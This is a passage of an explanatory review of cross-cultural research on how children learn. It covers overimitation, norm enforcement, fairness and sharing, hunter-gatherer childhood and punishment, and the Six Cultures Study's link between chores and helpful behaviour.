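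## Copying others and learning rules

A child who learns by watching has to work out which of an adult's actions are worth copying. In 2005 the psychologists Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten tested this with British three- and four-year-olds and with captive chimpanzees. An adult used a stick to get a reward out of a box. Some of the steps were useless, such as pushing the stick into a hole in the top that led nowhere near the reward. When the box was opaque, both the children and the chimpanzees often copied every step, which was sensible because they couldn't see which ones mattered. When the box was transparent, the chimpanzees skipped the useless steps, but the children still copied them even though they could see that those steps did nothing.

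In 2007 Derek Lyons and colleagues named this behaviour overimitation. According to the summary in *Cultural Variation in the Use of Overimitation by the Aka and Ngandu* (Berl and Hewlett, 2015), it is largely absent in Western children before 18 months, appears by the age of three and increases until at least five, and adults do it even more. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* reports that researchers have found no sign of it in bonobos or orangutans either.

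### Why children copy useless steps

Lyons and his colleagues thought the children were mistaken about causes. They proposed that a child who sees an adult handle an unfamiliar object on purpose assumes that everything the adult does is necessary. In their experiments, children kept copying useless steps under time pressure and even after being directly warned not to. The design of some tests may encourage the mistake. *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children* suggests that children copy more when the adult uses the same tool for the useful and the useless steps, and when they have already failed at the task themselves.

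Other psychologists think children copy to get on with people. In 2009 Harriet Over and Malinda Carpenter showed children cartoons in which a group of shapes shut another shape out. These children then copied an adult more closely than children who had seen a neutral cartoon. Children also overimitate less when the demonstrator is their own age or younger.

But most people copy even when there is nobody to please. For *Social Learning in the Real-World*, researchers set up a transparent puzzle box at a zoo. Visitors saw a stranger, apparently another visitor, open it once with useless steps and walk away. Most of the children and most of the adults, who didn't know they were in an experiment, then copied the useless steps. Children also copy unpleasant people as much as pleasant ones until they learn that there is more than one way to do the task, and then they prefer the pleasant person's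 way.

A third group of psychologists thinks children see the odd steps as a convention, like clinking glasses before drinking. In 2013 Stefanie Keupp and colleagues found that children copied useless steps more when an adult presented the whole sequence as a named activity than when the adult presented it as a way to get a result. The children also objected when a puppet left the useless steps out.

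These explanations predict different behavior. A child who copies because they misunderstand how the box works should copy just as much when alone. A child who wants to be liked should copy more when the adult is watching, and a child who has learned a rule should correct other people who skip the steps. Researchers have found some evidence for each prediction, so children probably copy for more than one reason. Children in different societies could therefore copy different amounts because they regard adults or rules differently, even if they understand the box equally well.

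### Bushman, Aka and Ngandu children

*Overimitation in Kalahari Bushman children and the origins of human cultural cognition* (Nielsen and Tomaselli, 2010) compared children from Brisbane with children from remote Bushman, or San, communities in southern Africa. The two groups overimitated at similar rates, and the Bushman children did so at every age tested, from two to 13. *Where Culture Takes Hold* (Nielsen, Mushin and colleagues, 2014) again found high rates among three- to six-year-olds in Bushman and Aboriginal Australian communities. Nielsen and his co-authors have called overimitation a "universal human trait".

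Berl and Hewlett doubted that these samples were varied enough to support the claim. San and Aboriginal communities have lived alongside Western farms, governments and churches for generations, and many San used to work on farms. Berl and Hewlett therefore tested the Aka, who have had much less contact with Western ways, and the neighbouring Ngandu, who have schools.

The box was transparent and held a piece of bubble gum. A man from the child's own community said "Watch me" and went through six steps three times. He tapped the right side of the box, tapped the left side, slid open a door on top, tapped the barrier beneath it, slid open the front door and took out the gum. Only the last two steps were necessary. He then said "Your turn" and took no further part.

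Berl and Hewlett counted a child as an imitator if the child copied even one useless step. They compared their results with earlier British ones:

| Group | Average age | Got the reward without copying useless steps |
|---|---|---|
| Aka children | 5.4 | 60% |
| Ngandu children | 5.4 | 15% |
| Aka adults | 28 | 11% |
| British toddlers | 1.9 | 67% |
| British toddlers | 2.5 | 50% |
| British children | 3.6 | 0% |
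| British children | 5.4 | 0% |

The British researchers classified each child by the child's main approach, which made it harder to count as an imitator. A British child who copied only one tap could have counted as skipping the useless steps, but an Aka child could not. The scoring is therefore unlikely to explain the gap between Aka and British children.

The difference between Aka and Ngandu children is less certain. The percentages cover only the 15 Aka and 13 Ngandu children who got the gum after watching the man. Nine of the Aka children and two of the Ngandu children skipped all the useless steps. If one of those nine had copied a single tap, the difference would no longer have been statistically significant at the usual level. The groups also did not differ significantly in how many useless steps they performed or in how closely they followed the order. The test was also a strange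 one for a forest child. *Construct validity in cross-cultural, developmental research* (Wen, Amir and colleagues, 2025) discusses this general problem with using experiments from one culture in another.

If the difference is real, the way Aka people treat one another may explain it. The Aka regard one another as equals whatever their age and expect people to do as they see fit, while the Ngandu teach children to respect elders. An Aka child may therefore see an adult's demonstration as one person's way of opening a box. The choice of demonstrator also mattered. When Berl and Hewlett first tried using a Ngandu man with the Aka, many children, especially girls, declined to take part out of deference to him. Another possibility is that Aka children mostly handle things whose workings they can see, and so learn to ignore steps that do nothing.

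Schooling may also help explain why children in some societies overimitate, or copy useless steps, more than children in others. In *Some culture is hiding in plain sight in research on child development*, Stengelin (2026) contrasts industrial societies, where children learn mainly from formal teaching and overimitation is widespread, with subsistence communities that put little emphasis on school, where children overimitate much less. But he bases the contrast on very few studies, and none of them separates the effect of schooling from that of everything else that comes with it. In 2020, Stengelin and two colleagues reported that societies differed in how much children overimitate, but not in whether they do it at all. The same year, Michelle Kline and colleagues concluded from two little-studied populations that people's copying of useless steps is short-lived and depends on the context.

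The capacity to overimitate may well be universal. Aka adults did it almost as reliably as British five-year-olds, which also suggests that the Aka start doing it later. But children don't seem equally ready to overimitate everywhere, which rules out Norenzayan and Heine's strongest grade of universal. The next grade requires that people everywhere do it for the same purpose, and nobody can say whether they do as long as psychologists disagree about what the purpose is.

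Aka children aged four to seven seem to copy more selectively, yet children in their society still learn to hunt, gather and cook. Children evidently don't need to copy every movement to learn by observation. Overimitation may still let them pick up a culture's tools and techniques quickly, as some researchers think, including those whose workings they can't see.

### Objecting when others break a rule

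Much of what children learn from other people is rules rather than causes. Conventional norms are shared rules that could have been different, such as how to greet someone or which side of the road to drive on. Even small children give such rules some weight. In *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences*, children aged three and a half chose their favorite items for a pretend tea party, then heard someone else recommend different ones. They gave up their own choice more often when the speaker presented the recommendation as what people always do than as a personal preference. Whether the speaker was an adult or a child made no difference. Still, the children who were told what people always do followed the recommendation only 28% of the time.

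Children may follow a rule only to stay out of trouble. *The emergence of human prosociality* notes that objecting when someone else breaks the rule is better evidence that a child cares about the rule itself, particularly if the breach does the child no harm. Western children start to object at about three, usually to a puppet that plays a game wrongly.

In *Children across societies enforce conventional norms but in culturally variable ways*, Kanngiesser, Schäfer and colleagues (2022) tested whether children elsewhere do the same, using real children instead of puppets. They studied 376 children aged five to eight. Some lived in the cities of La Plata in Argentina, Leipzig in Germany and Pune in India. The others came from five rural peoples: the Hai||om of Namibia, who gave up nomadic foraging only recently; the Wichí of Argentina, who gave it up more than a century ago; the Kikuyu and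 Samburu of Kenya; and the Quechua of Bolivia.

The game used 16 blocks, each red or blue and round or square. Half the children watched a video in which a man speaking their language told them that the way to play was to sort by colour. The other half learned to sort by shape. On another day, each child first watched a partner who had learned the same rule. The experimenters then paired children who had learned different rules, without telling them the rules differed, so the child watching saw the other apparently get the game wrong.

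Children intervened about three and a half times as often when the player seemed to be breaking the rule. This was true in all eight societies, although the difference was not clear in Leipzig. On average, a child watching a rule-breaker intervened about ten times per game.

Hai||om children objected most to rule-breaking, and Leipzig children least. Kanngiesser and colleagues had expected the Hai||om to object least, because hunter-gatherers tend to tolerate disobedience in children and adults in small communities are less likely to pay to punish unfairness in economic games. Hai||om children spend much of their time in rough play with other children, away from adults, so correcting one another may have come naturally to them. Children in Leipzig may already have been learning the attitude of German adults. In a survey of 57 societies, Germans thought confronting a rule-breaker less appropriate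 than Indians and Argentinians did, and gossiping or doing nothing more acceptable.

How children objected also varied. Children in all five rural groups mostly gave orders such as "No" or "Don't do it", while children in the three cities were about as likely to state the rule as to give an order, for example by saying which block should go where. Hai||om children relied much more on actions and gestures than on words. In every society children pointed, shook their heads or moved the blocks themselves, and seldom touched the other child.

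Objecting seldom worked. Only 20 of the 188 players switched to the other child's rule. Those 20 had faced an average of 22 interventions, compared with about nine for the players who did not switch.

In the experiment, the rule conflict always came second, when the children may have felt more at ease about speaking up. Head teachers gave consent at all five rural sites, so the children there were probably pupils, and children who have never been to school might react differently. The experimenters also couldn't tell whether children were defending the rule or helping a playmate who seemed to have forgotten it. Despite these weaknesses, the result is stronger evidence of a shared tendency than most in this field, because the same method produced the same kind of reaction in societies as different as the Samburu and the people of Pune.

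A child gives up nothing by objecting to a misplaced block. In 2020 Bailey House and colleagues tested whether children in six societies would give something up to punish another child's selfishness. In four of the six, children did so reliably by age nine or ten. Children everywhere may be ready to object when someone breaks a rule, while their willingness to give something up for fairness depends more on where they grow up.

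### Sharing and fairness

In 2015, Peter Blake and colleagues studied fairness in pairs of children from seven societies. One child saw a division of sweets between the two and could accept or refuse it. If the child refused, neither got anything. In every society, children came to refuse divisions that gave them less than their partner. Children refused divisions that gave them more in only some of the societies, including the United States, Canada and Uganda, and they started doing so later.

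A child who refuses the smaller share of sweets may be acting out of fairness, envy, or a wish not to lose. Refusing the larger share is harder to explain by self-interest, since the child gives up sweets to avoid being ahead. According to *The prefrontal cortex and (uniquely) human cooperation*, other primates show some signs of minding when they get less, but it is unclear whether any of them minds getting more. Dislike of getting less is therefore the better candidate for a universal trait. Amir and McAuliffe, in *Cross-cultural, developmental psychology*, prefer to call even this a "regularity", because they say a handful of societies can't prove that a trait is universal.

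Children's generosity develops in a similar way. In 2013 House and colleagues let children in six societies choose between getting two rewards for themselves and getting one while another child also got one. Young children behaved much alike in all six societies. Generosity fell as children approached middle childhood, and then differences between the societies grew as children came to behave like the adults around them.

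In 2020 House and another team tested a possible reason why children's sharing comes to differ between societies. They told children which choice was right, and varied which one they named. In every society, children responded more to what they had heard as they grew older, starting at about the ages when their sharing began to diverge. Adults' generosity correlated with what other members of their society thought was correct. House and his colleagues concluded that children everywhere develop the same sensitivity to norms, and that different norms then lead them to behave differently.

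Norms may not be the only cause of differences between societies. Amir and McAuliffe describe a study in Romania in which children from a poor neighbourhood were less generous to strangers than children from a richer one nearby. One interpretation is that children grow more cautious with strangers where life is hard, without anyone teaching them to. Children can adjust in this way and also follow norms. Experiments show that children respond to a norm when they are told about it, but not how much of the difference between societies comes from norms.

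Comparing peoples who live in the same place helps separate the effects of norms from those of living conditions. *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms* (Lew-Levy, Maurits and colleagues, 2026) does this in two villages that BaYaka foragers share with Bandongo fisher-farmers. A BaYaka person who has food is obliged to share it, and anyone may ask for some. The BaYaka believe that failing to share can anger the forest, which may then provide less. A Bandongo family treats its food as private property, owes shares to particular relatives such as elders and in-laws, and keeps track of debts. Its neighbours may accuse it of witchcraft if it has much more than they do. The two peoples also exchange meat, crops and labour, often between families that have been allies for generations.

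The researchers asked 66 adults how they had learned to share with their own people. Among the Bandongo, 63% said that someone had told or advised them, and 23% that they had watched and imitated. Among the BaYaka, 13% said they had been told or advised, and 77% that they had watched and imitated. One Bandongo woman remembered her father pointing out that she had cooked a meal and eaten all of it herself. Lew-Levy and colleagues suggest that Bandongo sharing rules need explaining because they depend on who the other person is, while a BaYaka child can pick up a general rule from seeing people share food around the camp. BaYaka children also have more chance to watch, because their households are larger, closer together and less private.

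The researchers also ran a game in which 179 people aged five and over could split two sweets with an anonymous recipient or keep both. They expected children to reach adult behaviour earlier when sharing with their own people than with the other group, but found no such difference. They concluded that children acquire both sets of norms by middle childhood.

That conclusion is stronger than the data support. The youngest children shared about 42% of the time and adults between 36% and 45%, so sharing hardly changed with age. This made it hard to tell when children reach adult behaviour, and the researchers' estimates ranged from about five years to 20. The game also seems a poor measure of BaYaka sharing. BaYaka adults gave up a sweet only 40% of the time, although they are obliged to share almost everything in daily life. Lew-Levy and colleagues say that choices about an anonymous person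 probably don't reflect how people share with those they know.

The interviews are better evidence of what the two peoples teach, but adults don't remember all the ways they learned. None of the BaYaka adults said they had learned to share by being sent to deliver food, yet during their fieldwork the researchers saw children carrying plates between households every evening.

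## Autonomy, play and punishment among hunter-gatherers

BaYaka children carry plates of food between households, but most anthropologists who write about hunter-gatherer childhood emphasize how little adults ask of children. Melvin Konner, who recorded how people responded to crying !Kung infants, wrote the best-known account of this in the 1970s. He combined observations of the !Kung with older ethnographies of other foragers and compared the result with how monkeys and apes raise their young. He presented his account as hypotheses that he hoped others would test, and several teams did.

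Konner (2016), in *Hunter-Gatherer Infancy and Childhood in the Context of Human Evolution*, reviews what those teams found. His main claims fare as follows:

| Claim | Among the !Kung | Among other foragers |
|---|---|---|
| Close physical contact, mostly with the mother | Someone is touching the infant about 90% of the time at 10–20 weeks and about 42% at 18 months | Ache infants spend over 90% of daylight touching a parent, but other people provide 60% of Efe infants' contact at 18 weeks |
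| Frequent nursing | About four times an hour, for two minutes each time | About every half hour among the Ache |
| Sleeping beside the mother | All infants, at least until weaning | Ache infants slept in their mothers' laps |
| Weaning at about three, with four years between births | Weaning at three to four | Weaning at about three among the Bofi, two and a half among the Hadza, and just over two among the Agta and Ache |
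| Indulgence | Adults answer crying promptly and rarely punish | Much the same among the Aka, Bofi and Ache, less so among the Hadza |
| Play in groups of mixed age and sex | Usual | Usual among the Hadza, Efe, Ache and Agta, though Aka groups may be all boys or all girls |
| Few assigned tasks | Children have almost no chores and need not find food | Hadza children fetch water and forage, and Agta children fish from early childhood |

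Konner's claims about infants hold up better than his claims about older children. But he accepts that newer research seriously challenges three parts of the model: late weaning and long birth intervals, the mother's dominant role in infant care in the first year, and children's freedom from work.

Other researchers, including Hrdy, have argued against looking for a single forager childhood. They think evolution gave people the ability to adjust childrearing to local conditions, so they expect foragers in different places to raise children differently. The !Kung seem to adjust in this way. Patricia Draper found that children in settled !Kung groups had more chores than children in groups that still moved around.

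### The Hadza and the Ache

The Hadza depart from Konner's model, even though they live more fully by foraging than almost any other people researchers have studied. Nicholas Blurton Jones, who worked with both peoples, called the Hadza "strikingly different" from the !Kung. He saw Hadza parents hit their children and heard them shout orders and prohibitions. Frank Marlowe, another anthropologist who lived with the Hadza, wrote that the children received a lot of affection and that parents rarely punished them. Both may be right if Hadza parents hit their children occasionally and !Kung parents hardly ever do. To be sure, researchers would have to count how often parents hit children in the same way in both places.

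Hadza children also find a good deal of their own food, mostly fruit. Alyssa Crittenden and colleagues measured what children aged three to 17 collected. Of the 34 who foraged at least once, 18 collected less than a quarter of the energy they needed for the day, and four collected all of it or more. Two girls brought home enough extra to help feed their disabled parents.

Blurton Jones and his colleagues attributed the contrast between Hadza and !Kung children to the land. In Hadza country, water is close to the food and hills help children find their way, whereas a child in the flat Kalahari can easily get lost or run out of water. They also found that a !Kung mother and child got more food per hour if the child stayed in camp and helped process food than if the child went along to gather. !Kung children's leisure may therefore be a sensible response to the Kalahari.

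The Ache of Paraguay hunted full-time in dense forest until the 1970s. Children under three seldom went more than a metre from their mothers, who gave up much of their food gathering to watch them. Men supplied 87% of the food. Kim Hill and Magdalena Hurtado, who studied the Ache for years, thought infants needed to stay this close to survive in a forest with dangerous animals. Adults hardly ever scolded children under four, who won most arguments by crying.

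Ache parents were as indulgent with infants as !Kung parents, but pushed them towards independence sooner. Mothers weaned children at about two, and for weeks afterwards the children screamed and hit them. Once children were past five, adults made them walk on forest trips instead of carrying them. By eight, children could follow an adult's trail through the forest, and by twelve a girl might bring in as much food as a woman. Much of this account is reconstructed, because the researchers arrived after the Ache had settled at a mission.

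### Knives, fires and commands

Many foragers think nobody has the right to make another person do something, and they apply this to children too. The Batek, who forage in the Malaysian rainforest, consider it wrong for a parent to force a child to obey. The anthropologist Kirk Endicott calls their ideal "cooperative autonomy", because people decide for themselves what to do but must also help others and avoid violence.

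*How Do Hunter-Gatherer Children Learn Social and Gender Norms?* (Lew-Levy, Lavi and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 77 publications and found similar ideas in many places. Wik parents in Australia do not interfere when an 18-month-old plays with a sharp knife or near a fire. The Nayaka of southern India say that a baby feeds itself by reaching for the breast. Among the Dene of Canada, an adult may do a task with special care and in silence so that a child can watch, but will not insist that the child pay attention.

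Adults do set limits. Aka adults pull infants away from hot pots, and commands are the most common form of Aka teaching. Hadza and BaYaka parents told researchers that they left children behind because of bad weather, dangerous animals or rough ground. Hunter-gatherer adults seem distinctive in seldom using force when a child ignores them. According to *How Do Hunter-Gatherer Children Learn Subsistence Skills?*, children in several societies, including the San and the Batek, have learned the main hazards around them by the age of six, partly from their parents. It would help to know how often children with this much freedom cut or burn themselves, but ethnographers usually don't count injuries.

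From about age two, children spend much of the day in a playgroup of children aged two to 16, with no adult in charge. Konner points out that a foraging band is too small for children to play only with others their own age. An Aka camp has 20 to 35 people, about half of them under 15, or roughly one child for each year of age.

Children don't always join the playgroup by choice. Batek mothers, like Paliyan mothers in southern India and Anangu mothers in Australia, encourage children to join by ignoring them or showing no concern when they get hurt. Older children then look after the younger ones and teach them. *Where innovations flourish* reports that when researchers observed Hadza and BaYaka children learning to find food, other children did about 75% of the teaching. But adults were within sight or hearing 57–69% of the time. In the Aka forest camps Adam Boyette studied, 70% of children's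 play was out of adults' view. Supervision varies, and children who seem unsupervised often have an adult within earshot.

Children learn many subsistence skills by playing together. In the 58 publications that Lew-Levy's team reviewed on these skills, parents gave infants and toddlers small bows, baskets or digging sticks. Children then practised in the playgroup, and most could gather plants and catch small animals well by the end of middle childhood. Hadza children also learn from one another how to catch weaverbirds, which adults don't catch.

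Harder skills take more help and far more time to learn. Adults mostly save direct instruction for adolescents who are learning to hunt large animals or make complicated tools. Among the Chabu of Ethiopia, boys choose their own hunting teachers. Ache men don't reach their peak as hunters until their late thirties or forties.

Long practice in childhood may matter less for simpler skills. Blurton Jones and Marlowe held skill contests among the Hadza, and adolescents who had been away at boarding school climbed trees and shot arrows as well as those who had stayed at home. Men dug tubers as well as women did, though women have had much more practice.

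### What mixed-age play is supposed to teach

In 2009 the American psychologist Peter Gray argued that play of this kind teaches the sharing and self-control that forager life depends on. Anyone who is unhappy can leave a game, so a child who wants it to continue must keep the others content. A ten-year-old who wrestles with a six-year-old has to hold back or lose a playmate. A child who sticks to the rules when breaking them would be easier is practising self-control. Gray thinks that after years of this, children find it natural to treat one another as equals.

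He based this on ethnographies and on a survey of ten anthropologists who had lived with foragers and who reported that children had a great deal of free time. In one of the ethnographies, Colin Turnbull described Mbuti children in the Congo forest acting out quarrels they had seen among adults and trying to settle them better than the adults had. Such accounts show that play gives children the chance to practise cooperation, but not that children who play more become more cooperative.

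Boyette compared 50 Aka children with 48 children of the neighbouring Ngandu farmers. The Aka children did less play-fighting and played fewer competitive games, as Gray would predict for a people who discourage rivalry. But the same difference would appear if children simply copied adult values in their games, so it does not show that play creates those values. Children in some other forager peoples, such as the Hai||om, spend a lot of time in rough play.

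Lew-Levy's review of social norms concludes that adults actively teach sharing in infancy, before children join the playgroup, so children can't first learn it through play. The review does conclude that children learn to cooperate through play, but only 23 of the 77 publications it covers contain quantitative data, and only one reports an experiment.

In 2013 Angeline Lillard and colleagues reviewed studies of pretend play, mostly with Western children, and found little basis for strong claims that it improves self-control or social skills. Their conclusion may not apply to years spent in a mixed-age group. A more relevant test would compare the generosity and self-control of children in the same camps who spend different amounts of time in the playgroup.

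### Hours of work and play

*Socioecology shapes child and adolescent time allocation* (Lew-Levy, Reckin and colleagues, 2022) is the largest comparison of how forager children spend their time. It combines more than 85,000 observations of 690 children aged 3 to 18 from twelve societies. The figures are shares of observations, which the table also converts into hours by assuming a twelve-hour day.

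| Activity | Age | Share of observations | Hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play | 3–6 | 9–58%, depending on the society | 1.1–7.0 |
| Finding or growing food | 7–12 | 1–26%, overall 11% | 0.1–3.1, overall 1.3 |
| Housework | 7–12 | 3–20%, overall 12% | 0.4–2.4, overall 1.4 |
| Looking after younger children | 7–12 | 1–10% | 0.1–1.2 |
| Finding or growing food | 13–18 | overall 21% | 2.5 |
| Housework | 13–18 | overall 19% | 2.3 |

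On these figures, a typical child of seven to twelve does a little under three hours of food production and housework a day, and a teenager does nearly five. That is more work than the idea of a carefree childhood suggests, but it leaves most of the day free. Children spend their free time resting as well as playing. In a study Konner cites, Aka and Bofi children aged four to twelve spent 31% of the day playing and 38% lying around.

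Children in one society spend 26 times as much of the day on food work as children in another, so the range between societies is more informative than the averages. An earlier survey of ethnographies by Carol Ember and Christiane Cunnar found that forager children aged six to ten worked less on average than the children of farmers and herders, but that their work varied most.

Lew-Levy and colleagues also found that children did less childcare, and probably less housework, where there were more dangerous animals or where water was scarce or dirty. But children did not spend less time producing food in these places, which weakens Blurton Jones's explanation of why !Kung children don't forage. Boys did less childcare than girls, particularly where men produced most of the food.

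These results need caution, because the "dangerous" places were the African ones, where elephants and hippopotamuses live. Rainfall and plant growth made little difference, but eleven of the twelve societies live in warm climates. The observers also used different methods and definitions, and some defined childcare more broadly than others. Time is an imperfect measure of contribution, because a child digging roots in a good patch may bring home more in an hour than another child does in three.

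### Correction and physical punishment

Foragers who don't hit children still correct them. According to the review of social norms, adults distract misbehaving children, persuade them to stop, make threatening gestures or ignore them. The Batek, the Warlpiri of Australia and the Gros Ventre of the North American plains warn that a frightening figure will come for bad children. Chabu hunters tease the boys they are teaching, and Inuit adults ask small children playful but alarming questions. The Crow and Blackfeet sometimes poured water over children or dunked them to stop them crying or make them obey. An ethnographer might not record that as a physical punishment, but the child might consider it one.

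Forager societies also differ in how strongly they disapprove of hitting. Among the Aka, a parent who hits an infant gives the other parent grounds for divorce. The Hadza are evidently more tolerant of hitting.

Physical punishment is common in the wider ethnographic record but far from universal. In 2005 Carol Ember and Melvin Ember analysed codes for it in the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample. According to a blog post, *Spanking children* (2022), they found frequent or typical use in 40% of the societies, and rare or no use among some hunter-gatherers. The 40% figure is approximate because it comes second-hand. The other 60% could include societies where parents occasionally hit their children.

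The Embers found that frequent physical punishment was more likely in societies with marked social ranks, government above the level of the local community, and a long history of using foreign money. They suggested that parents in such societies, knowingly or not, prepare children for a life in which some people have power over others. Among societies that no outside government had stopped from fighting, physical punishment was also more common in those with frequent wars. Physical punishment was not related to the homicide rate.

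Lansford and Dodge (2008), in *Cultural Norms for Adult Corporal Punishment of Children*, analysed the same sample, using coders' ratings of how often and how harshly adults punished children. They also found more punishment in societies that fought more wars and trained children to be aggressive. They favour the explanation that hitting children helps to make a society violent, while the Embers emphasise how the society shapes the parents. Both explanations fit the correlation, which compares societies at only one point in time.

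Bofi farmers demand obedience, but Bofi foragers, who live nearby and speak the same language, rarely order children about or punish them. Neither climate nor language can explain that difference. Differences in rank might, since the foragers treat people of all ages and both sexes as equals, but so might the demands of farm work. The Hadza complicate the Embers' account because they have little inequality, yet some of them hit their children.

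### Whether living foragers are a guide to the past

Konner and many others care about forager childhood because people lived by foraging for more than 90% of our species' history. One objection is that living foragers are not relics of that past and differ too much from one another to represent it. Nikhil Chaudhary, who studies the BaYaka, said in a 2023 University of Cambridge statement that today's foragers "must not be thought of as 'living fossils'". The Efe get most of their calories from farmers' crops, and five of the twelve societies in the time-use comparison get more than three-quarters of their food from farming, herding or trade.

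Lew-Levy and her co-authors accept this, but reply that the differences make the similarities more striking. If peoples in the Kalahari, the Malaysian rainforest and northern Canada all leave children to learn largely for themselves, something about foraging life probably encourages it. The argument is fairly persuasive for close contact with infants and for mixed-age play, which recur in very different places. It doesn't support the idea of a carefree childhood without work, because foraging societies differ in how much work children do.

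Even if hunter-gatherer societies shared a pattern of childrearing, that would not show that children need it. Chaudhary and his co-author, the child psychiatrist Annie Swanepoel, suggest that Western children may suffer from having fewer carers and less mixed-age play than forager children, but they call for research to test this. They also warn against idealising forager childhoods, which include many hardships.

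The similarities are less independent than they look. Jared Diamond, in *Bringing Up Children*, counts only about half a dozen dedicated studies of children among peoples who still get much of their food by foraging, and four of the six peoples he lists are African. Lew-Levy's two reviews cover many more, but they deliberately leave out foragers with strong ranks, such as the Kwakiutl of the Pacific Northwest, who lived on wild food and kept slaves. Foragers who value equality are likely to respect children's autonomy too, so this choice made the reviewers more likely to find it. Including the Kwakiutl might have shown that some forager children had very little say over their own lives.

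## Chores and the care of younger children

Children of farmers and herders generally work more than forager children, and many of them spend much of the day minding a younger brother or sister. Beatrice and John Whiting, married researchers at Harvard, thought this work taught children to be helpful. Their main evidence came from the Six Cultures Study, which they began with colleagues in the early 1950s.

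### Six communities and 134 children

The Six Cultures field teams lived in six communities between 1954 and 1956. *Altruistic and egoistic behavior in six cultures* (Chasdi, 1993) lists them as Nyansongo, a Gusii community in Kenya where Robert and Barbara LeVine worked; Juxtlahuaca, a Mixtec neighbourhood in Mexico; Tarong, a hamlet in the northern Philippines; Taira, a village in Okinawa; Khalapur, a settlement of the Rajput caste in northern India; and Orchard Town in New England. The teams watched children where they lived, whereas most earlier comparisons between cultures had judged children's behaviour indirectly, through projective tests or doll play (Chasdi, 1993).

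The children in *A Cross-Cultural Analysis of Sex Differences in the Behavior of Children* (Whiting and Edwards, 1973) were between three and 11 years old, and half were girls. A researcher and a bilingual local assistant watched one child at a time for five minutes, usually in the child's house or yard, and wrote down what happened. They did this about 17 times for each child over six to 14 months. Coders at Harvard then went through some 8,500 interactions and recorded what prompted each act by the child and what followed it. They started with more than 70 kinds of act and later grouped the main ones into 12.

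Some of these kinds of behavior differ only in the child's purpose. A boy who tells his sister to get off a wall because their mother forbids climbing is "suggesting responsibly". If he wants the spot for himself, he is "dominating". The coders had to infer the purpose from the written notes.

A child's score for each kind of act was that act's share of everything the child did, so the scores can't show who helps most often in a day. If two girls each offer help three times an hour but one talks far more, the talkative girl gets the lower score for helping.

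In *Children of Six Cultures* (1975), the Whitings arranged the acts along two dimensions. The first runs from nurturant and responsible behaviour (offering help, offering comfort, suggesting responsibly) to dependent and dominant behaviour (seeking help, seeking attention, ordering others about for one's own ends). The second runs from sociable and intimate behaviour, such as friendly talk and touching, to authoritarian and aggressive behaviour, such as reprimanding and hitting. On the first dimension, they reported how many children in each community scored above the median for the whole sample:

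| Community | Children observed | Above the median for nurturant and responsible behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Nyansongo, Kenya | 16 | 100% |
| Juxtlahuaca, Mexico | 22 | 73% |
| Tarong, Philippines | 24 | 63% |
| Taira, Okinawa | 24 | 29% |
| Khalapur, India | 24 | 25% |
| Orchard Town, United States | 24 | 8% |

Every child in Nyansongo was above the median, compared with only two of the 24 in Orchard Town, which is a very large difference for this field. But a child could get a low score by often asking adults for attention, which Whiting and Edwards say is common in New England classrooms, so a low score doesn't mean that the Orchard Town children were unkind.

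### Why the Whitings credited work

The Whitings thought the ranking reflected how much work mothers had and how much of it they passed on. Nyansongo women worked four or five hours a day in their gardens. Each left her baby with another child, preferably a girl under ten, because older girls were at school or in the fields. Orchard Town mothers had fewer children and needed little such help.

*Effects of Urbanization on Children's Behavior*, a first-hand account from Cultural Survival, reports that children who took part in the work their families lived on were more altruistic than children who only did housecleaning. The researchers proposed that a child who believes her family depends on her gets into the habit of considering what others need. They also thought adults had to leave the child to do the job alone, because a mother who stays home and asks for help is still supervising, so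 the child isn't really responsible for anything.

Adults usually wait to give children chores or the care of younger children until they can manage the work. *Ecocultural Niches of Middle Childhood* (National Research Council, 1984) reports a widespread belief that children begin to acquire sense between five and seven. At about that age they can also carry out a long task in the right order without reminders. To wash clothes, for example, a child must collect the basket, clothes and soap, take them to the river and do each step in turn. A girl whose older sisters looked after her then starts caring for younger children herself, and the mother manages the whole group from a distance.

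This explanation is uncertain because the six communities also differ in other ways. Taira, Khalapur and Orchard Town had more specialised occupations, valued schooling more and were governed by institutions outside the community. The Cultural Survival article itself links these conditions to more selfish behaviour, because children see their parents depending on strangers and because schools encourage personal ambition. Under either explanation, children in the other three communities would be the least selfish.

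The number of children observed adds little here, because a theory about villages' economies, schools and customs can be tested on only six communities. If the six had been ranked at random, the three simpler ones would have taken the top three places one time in 20. The field teams also chose communities that interested them, so the six don't represent societies in general.

Household type is a weaker alternative explanation. Families in both Nyansongo and Khalapur favoured patrilineal extended households, in which sons stay near their fathers, yet the two communities ranked first and fifth on the first dimension. The Whitings instead linked these households to the second dimension, because children in them were more authoritarian and aggressive. Household type may still affect part of the first dimension, since children who lived with grandparents sought attention less.

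Researchers can separate such influences better by comparing people who share a culture but do different work. Robert Edgerton did this with adults from four East African peoples, each of which included both herders and farmers, as the National Research Council chapter describes. Herders and farmers tended to hold different values, but a person's ethnic group predicted their values better than their work did. Edgerton didn't study helpfulness in children, so his result doesn't refute the Whitings, but it suggests that work may explain less than a comparison of six villages implies.

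### Boys who did girls' work

Comparing children within a community who get different tasks also holds culture constant. Girls in the six communities did more housework and infant care than boys. Whiting and Edwards found no reliable sex difference in offering help or comfort at ages three to six, but from seven to 11 girls did both significantly more. They took this as evidence of training, although an inherited difference could also first appear at that age. Orchard Town girls, who seldom looked after infants, offered help and comfort less than girls in the other five communities.

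The anthropologist Carol Ember found a better test in 1968, while working among the Luo of western Kenya. Many households in her community happened to have no girl of the right age to look after a baby, so boys did it. As in the rural Kenyan comparison of older sisters and brothers, this makes it less likely that the carers did the work because they were gentle to begin with. Ember compared these boys with similar boys who did little of this work, and with girls. She observed the children when they were not working, so any difference would have to be a habit carried over from their chores.

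Whiting and Edwards, summarising Ember's results, report that boys who did many girls' chores inside the homestead behaved more like girls than other boys did. They were less aggressive, sought help and attention less, ordered others about less for their own benefit, and tried more often to get others to follow the rules. Fetching water and firewood, which also counted as girls' work but took boys away from home, made little difference. Ember did not find the expected difference in nurturance either. Boys who spent their days caring for a baby were no more likely than other boys to offer people help or comfort.

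That missing result weakens the case that looking after babies teaches children to be nurturing. The study supports the responsible half of the Whitings' first dimension but not the nurturant half. The significance tests that Whiting and Edwards report are also for a trend across all three groups, with the girls at one end, so they are weaker evidence about the two groups of boys than they look. A boy with no sister of the right age also differs from other boys in more than his chores, since he grows up without such a sister's company.

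### The company children keep

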